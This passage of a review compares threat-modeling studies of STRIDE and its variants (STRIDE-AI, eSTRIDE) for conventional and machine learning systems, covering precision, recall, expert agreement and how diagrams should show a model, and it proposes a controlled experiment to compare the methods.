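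Suppose a spam filter faces 50 real threats. A team spends ten hours on it and reports 20 threats, of which 15 are real and 5 are mistakes. The 15 are true positives (TP), the 5 are false positives (FP), and the 35 threats that the team overlooked are false negatives (FN). Two standard measures follow:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 15/20 = 75%

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 15/50 = 30%.

The team's productivity is 1.5 correct threats per hour.

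Each of these measures can mislead on its own. A team that reports one obvious threat gets a precision of 100%, and a team that copies out a whole library, as ThreatFinderAI's users could, can get a recall of 100%. High productivity can also hide careless work. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), one team of students found ten correct threats in 55 minutes, more than twice the hourly rate of any other team, but also reported 30 wrong ones.

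Recall is the hardest to measure because it requires knowing what the real threats are. Researchers usually draw up a reference list, but if the list is incomplete, a team may lose marks for finding a threat that isn't on it.

When no such list exists, researchers can check whether analysts agree with each other. *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security* argues that this is a suitable substitute because the objective truth is hard to establish. But analysts can agree and still be wrong. For example, two people who look up raw data in STRIDE-AI's general table will both leave out tampering.

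### What students miss

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students analyze a digital publishing system for newspapers. In the first two years, ten teams worked on a version with no security controls. They drew a data-flow diagram, matched its elements to the STRIDE categories, and searched Microsoft's catalog of threat trees for threats that applied.

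The average team found 21 real threats, reported 5 wrong ones and missed 39. Average recall was 36%, but one team raised that figure by finding 53 of 55 threats. The median team found about a quarter.

The low recall is striking because the students had the threat catalog in front of them. Two experts decided which entries in the catalog applied to the system, and counted an entry as missed if a team gave no example of it. Scandariato and colleagues suspect that the number of entries overwhelmed the teams. The catalog has as many as 20 for denial of service, the category with the most missed threats. STRIDE-AI's tables and ThreatFinderAI's library also give analysts lists of possible threats, so their users could have the same trouble if the lists get long.

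The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and did not seem to realize how many threats they had missed. Teams that spent more time on the analysis did not find more threats.

Like the ThreatFinderAI test, the study can't show whether people would find a threat missing from the list they were given, because a threat counted as correct only if the experts could relate it to an entry in the catalog.

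In the third year, four teams analyzed a version with controls for authentication and authorization. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements instead of 14, and they spent about 74 hours instead of 25. Recall fell slightly, to 31%. Four teams are too few to show whether the added controls made the task harder.

More useful evidence from that year concerns whether the analysis improved the design. The teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, they assumed that some kind of login existed, and their access rules didn't cover deleting information. Afterwards, they considered how customers could tell the real service from a fake one, and they required secure transmission of passwords and time limits on sessions. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the system a second time. Even so, better requirements are closer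 to the purpose of threat modeling than a longer list of threats.

### Two ways of reading the same diagram

*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) reports a controlled experiment with 110 master's students in 27 teams. The teams analyzed a home monitoring system whose sensors report problems such as smoke. Some teams used STRIDE per element, which examines each part of a diagram of the system separately, and the others used STRIDE per interaction, which examines pairs of parts and the data passing between them. Mbaka and Tuma later repeated the experiment with 45 students, mostly in pairs.

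| Study and method | Precision | Recall | Correct threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, years one and two | 81% | 36% | 1.8 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, year three | 76% | 31% | 0.5 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per element | 60% | 62% | 4.35 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per interaction | 60% | 49% | 3.27 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per element | 40% | Not measured | 2.5 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per interaction | 43% | Not measured | 3.57 |

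The difference in recall, 62% versus 49%, is the only statistically significant difference between the two methods in the table. In the repeat experiment, the per-interaction teams scored slightly higher on both measures, but the results varied too much for Mbaka and Tuma to show either a difference or equivalence.

The hourly rates are not comparable across the studies, because Scandariato and colleagues added up the hours of every team member, while the two experiments appear to have measured elapsed time. Dividing the per-element rates by the usual team size (four in the original experiment and two in the repeat) gives about 1.1 and 1.3 correct threats per person per hour. Both are lower than the 1.8 in the earlier study, although the undivided rates in the table are higher.

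Precision also depends on the marking rules. Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat as wrong if it lacked a description, even when the student had chosen the right element and category. One team had 63 wrong answers. Some of the low precision therefore reflects missing descriptions rather than poor security judgment.

Tuma and Scandariato's reference lists have a different weakness. The teams drew slightly different diagrams, so one of the researchers made a separate list for each diagram. This is fair to the teams, but presumably a team's recall didn't fall when it missed threats to a component it forgot to draw. A team analyzing a machine learning system could therefore leave out the supplier's training data and still get a high recall.

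One observation from the experiment supports giving datasets special attention. The students were better at finding threats to data that crossed a trust boundary, and they made more false claims about processes and data stores. Tuma and Scandariato think that tampering with a data store inside the boundary is harder to recognize because the analyst has to work out how an attacker could get past the system's defenses. Labels and training sets are often kept in such stores. A separate row for them might help, but the experiment didn't test that.

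Teams in both experiments reported relatively few repudiation and elevation of privilege threats. STRIDE-AI's general tables would offer little help with repudiation.

### Adding an asset analysis at two automotive firms

Of these studies, *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, comes closest to testing an approach that starts from assets, but it involved conventional systems. It compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a version in which the team analyzes the system's assets and adds information to the diagram before looking for threats. The participants were 15 practitioners at two automotive organizations in different countries. At each organization, the researchers observed two teams analyzing the same system, one with each method.

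Participants found threats at the same rate with each method, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. In an earlier version of the research, Tuma and colleagues (2019) reported that participants who considered risk first wrote detailed attack scenarios and discussed whether each attack was feasible. Those who left risk until last found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early.

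This is encouraging for asset-centric methods, because a company would usually rather learn about one attack that could stop a car than several that could expose its radio settings. The result is also plausible, since people who have just discussed which assets matter most would look for threats to those first.

However, there were only four teams, so the difference may partly reflect who was on them. eSTRIDE also follows scenarios that can involve several elements, while ordinary STRIDE goes through the diagram element by element. Following scenarios might have helped even without a list of assets. The result also depends on how the researchers decided which threats had high priority. A method that ranks assets first has an advantage if the same ranking determines which threats count as important.

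### Do experts agree on what needs protection?

An asset-centric analyst must decide which security properties each asset needs. In *On inter-Rater reliability of information security experts*, Shoufan and Damiani (2017) tested a similar judgment. They asked 20 security experts to assess the need for confidentiality, integrity and availability (three of the six properties in STRIDE) in 45 scenarios where drones exchange data with the ground.

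Shoufan and Damiani measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Here *P* is how often two experts give the same answer, averaged over all pairs and scenarios, and *P*ₑ is how often they would do so by chance. If half of all answers are "high" and half are "low", two people answering at random would agree half the time, so *P*ₑ is 0.5. If the experts agree 60% of the time, κ is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 20%. A kappa of 20% therefore means that the experts' agreement was a fifth of the way from chance to perfect, not that they agreed on a fifth of the scenarios.

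Agreement among the 20 experts was low, with kappa between 13.8% and 20.1%. They agreed more on scenarios that most of them thought needed tight security. Fourteen tended to favor a particular rating whatever the scenario, and the other six agreed with each other more.

Damiani later co-wrote STRIDE-AI, and the result raises the question of whether its tables depend on which expert does the rating. The Light-source case doesn't require confidentiality for any asset, and another expert might easily have disagreed. An expert who favors high ratings might have made the opposite mistake and required it for every asset.

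Clear definitions may improve agreement. When two experts marked the students' reports for Scandariato and colleagues, they initially disagreed about fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. They had already settled which catalog entries applied, so their question was much narrower than "How much confidentiality does this need?" The two figures use different measures and can't be compared directly, but they suggest that STRIDE-AI's questions about an asset's functions could improve agreement if they narrow the judgment in the same way.

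Shoufan and Damiani found that small panels were less reliable, but that adding experts beyond ten brought no further improvement. They recommend testing panels on practice problems and looking for subgroups that agree. This could produce more consistent tables, but choosing people because they agree risks choosing people who make the same mistakes.

### How should a diagram show a model?

Most of the other case studies of machine learning systems start from diagrams. This avoids the long asset inventory, but the analyst has to choose a symbol for the model, and STRIDE's chart assigns different threats to each symbol.

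Wilhjelm and Younis (2020), in *A Threat Analysis Methodology for Security Requirements Elicitation*, combine STRIDE with a library of known attacks to find attacks on machine learning systematically, alongside conventional threats. Their diagram shows a system that obtains its model from a third party. According to Mauri and Damiani, Wilhjelm and Younis divide the model into input, processing and output, look for ways to attack each part, and rank the threats with a "bug bar", a scale of severity levels.

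Alatwi and Morisset (2022) study a network intrusion detection system, which uses a model to distinguish attacks from ordinary traffic. They apply STRIDE to conventional threats and draw attack trees for threats to machine learning.

In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Janno Jaal and Hayretdin Bahsi review both studies and then analyze a healthcare system. Each of the three pairs of researchers drew the deployed model differently.

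| Study | Symbol for the deployed model | Threats that the chart assigns |
|---|---|---|
| Wilhjelm and Younis | Process | All six |
| Alatwi and Morisset | External entity | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Jaal and Bahsi | Data store | Tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service |

Treating a model as an external entity is the worst choice when the team runs the model itself, because the chart wouldn't prompt an analyst to ask whether someone could alter or steal it. Alatwi and Morisset's attack trees can fill some of this gap, but the analyst would then be finding those threats with the trees rather than with STRIDE.

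Jaal and Bahsi treated the model registry, which holds the trained models and information about them, as a data store because it answers requests much as a database does. That is reasonable for the stored files. But in their diagram, the healthcare system also sends patient data to the registry and gets predictions back, which requires a running program to load the model and calculate them. If the diagram showed that program as a separate process, the chart would also prompt the analyst to consider a fake prediction service (spoofing) and a model file that runs hidden commands when the program opens it (elevation of privilege).

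So the threats to trained weights still depend on a choice the analyst makes, as they do in STRIDE-AI, but the analyst now chooses a symbol in the diagram instead of a row in the table.

### Eighteen threats in a healthcare system

Jaal and Bahsi's system collects readings from patients' blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen sensors, and uses a model to help doctors make decisions. They assume the medical institution develops the model itself. Their diagram has 39 elements, of which 14 concern machine learning: four processes, nine data flows and the registry.

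They examined the machine learning elements one by one and found 18 threats, ten conventional and eight specific to machine learning. Unlike STRIDE-AI's tables, their diagram had an obvious place for evasion, which they list as tampering with the patient data on its way to the model. That category fits an attacker who alters someone else's data in transit, but it fits less well if a patient deliberately feeds false readings to his own sensor, because the data then reaches the model as he sent it.

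The analysis depends heavily on where the trust boundaries are drawn. Jaal and Bahsi assume that an element is secure if it exchanges data only with other elements inside the same boundary. They put training and tuning in one boundary, so they do not look for threats to the trained model as it passes between those steps. They say organizational procedures can protect the model, but a dishonest employee with access to both steps could get around those procedures.

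Jaal and Bahsi had no complete list of threats to compare with their own, so they surveyed four experts from their professional networks. All four agreed that the threats were relevant and that a data store was a valid symbol for the registry. This is some evidence of good precision, although the experts may have been reluctant to criticize researchers they knew.

The experts' comments are more informative about recall. The experts mentioned insiders, rogue employees, privilege escalation, physical attacks, human errors and backdoors. Jaal and Bahsi replied that these weren't specific to machine learning, but conceded that they could reconsider insiders and privilege escalation for the machine learning assets, and that backdoors could affect model development. If the expert who suggested backdoors meant hidden triggers in a model, leaving them out was a serious omission. Four people answering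 a survey found several gaps, and an independent team doing its own analysis might have found more.

Jaal and Bahsi prefer ordinary STRIDE to STRIDE-AI partly because they consider failure mode and effects analysis too complex for security staff who don't know safety engineering. They may be right, but they did not ask anyone to try both methods. An easy method can also miss threats. The students in Scandariato and colleagues' study found STRIDE fairly easy but missed most of the threats.

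### Testing the defenses on pedestrian detection

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) organizes security work by stage of the machine learning lifecycle, from design to monitoring. Its framework has security tasks for each stage and eight roles, including data scientists, data engineers and business managers. The paper applies the framework to a pedestrian detection system, using STRIDE to identify threats and choose controls.

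They also test the system under several kinds of attack and measure the trade-off between security and performance. This trade-off matters for pedestrian detection because a defense that slows the system could itself cause an accident.

These experiments go further than the other case studies, which analyze threats only on paper, but they test the defenses rather than the threat modeling. Researchers can run experiments only on attacks they have thought of. Suppose an attacker can alter camera images so that the system misses 40% of pedestrians, and a new training method reduces this to 10%. That result would justify using the training method, but it wouldn't show whether the analysts had overlooked a different attack, such as using a stolen password to replace the whole model.

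### The studies by design

| Study | Starting point | Design | What the researchers measured or produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues | Diagram | 14 student teams, with no comparison group | Precision, recall and time |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Diagram | 27 student teams, two methods | Precision, recall and time |
| Mbaka and Tuma | Diagram | 22 student teams, assigned at random to two methods | Precision and time |
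| Tuma and colleagues | Diagram, with or without an asset analysis | Four teams of practitioners | Number and priority of threats |
| Shoufan and Damiani | Security properties | 20 experts, 45 scenarios | Agreement |
| Wilhjelm and Younis | Diagram and attack library | Case study | Threats ranked by severity |
| Alatwi and Morisset | Diagram and attack trees | Case study | Conventional threats and attacks on machine learning |
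| Jaal and Bahsi | Diagram | Case study and survey of four experts | 18 threats and the experts' opinions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Lifecycle stages | Case study with experiments | Effects of defenses on security and performance |
| Mauri and Damiani, Light-source | Assets | Case study | Threats and DREAD scores |
| Von der Assen and colleagues, healthcare test | Asset symbols and threat library | Seven users, with no comparison group | Coverage of 44 known threats, and usability |
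| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, Enterprise RAG | Assets and capabilities | Case study of their employer's product | Main assets and attack requirements |
| Kumar and colleagues | Development steps and attack list | Two case studies | Attacks that apply |

None of these studies compares STRIDE-AI with another method on the same system. The controlled experiments compare ways of using a diagram, and the case studies that start from assets have no second group of analysts for comparison.

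### A test that could settle the matter

A fair test would give every team the same documents about one real system. A spam filter would work if it had a third-party model, an outside annotation firm and customers who could report mistakes. Researchers would randomly assign half the teams to use STRIDE-AI and half to use STRIDE on a data-flow diagram.

They would also give a short list of known machine learning attacks to a random half of the teams in each group. Otherwise, they couldn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of knowing about attacks. STRIDE-AI's published tables include a column of known attacks, so they would have to remove it for teams without the list.

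The number of teams depends on how much their results vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* in average recall, at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / *d*²

teams, where σ is the standard deviation of recall between teams. Scandariato and colleagues' first ten teams had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. To detect a difference of 15 points, the researchers would need 44 teams for each method. Without the one team that found almost everything, the standard deviation drops to 14.3 points and the requirement to 15 teams. With two people per team, the experiment would therefore need between 60 and 176 people, which is feasible. Tuma and Scandariato had 110.

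People outside the experiment would draw up the reference list before it starts. Some should begin with assets, some with a diagram and some with an attack catalog, so that the list doesn't favor one method. They could also plant a few flaws in the system, such as labels that someone can change without invalidating a signature, and confirm by testing that each flaw can be exploited. They would rate the severity of every threat before seeing any team's report.

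The teams will probably find real threats that are missing from the list. Judges who don't know which method a team used would review these threats and add the valid ones to the list for all teams. The judges should grade the description of the attack and ignore its STRIDE category, so that a team that understands evasion gets credit whether it calls evasion spoofing or tampering.

The researchers would then compare precision, recall, recall of the most severe threats, and hours per person, including time spent learning the method. They could also measure how often teams using the same method found the same threats.

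If the STRIDE-AI teams found more threats only when nobody had the attack list, this would suggest that the asset tables partly make up for missing knowledge of attacks, and that a short list of attacks would provide the same help with less work. If they also found more threats when everyone had the list, starting from assets would have a benefit beyond making up for that missing knowledge. If the list helped both groups and the choice of method made little difference, a company should spend its staff training budget on teaching people about attacks.

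The researchers should repeat the test on a different kind of system, with practitioners as well as students, because a single experiment can be misleading. Mbaka and Tuma cite Labunets and colleagues, who found that people identified more threats with a visual method of risk assessment than with a textual one. When Labunets's group ran the experiment again, people identified threats of equivalent quality with the two methods.
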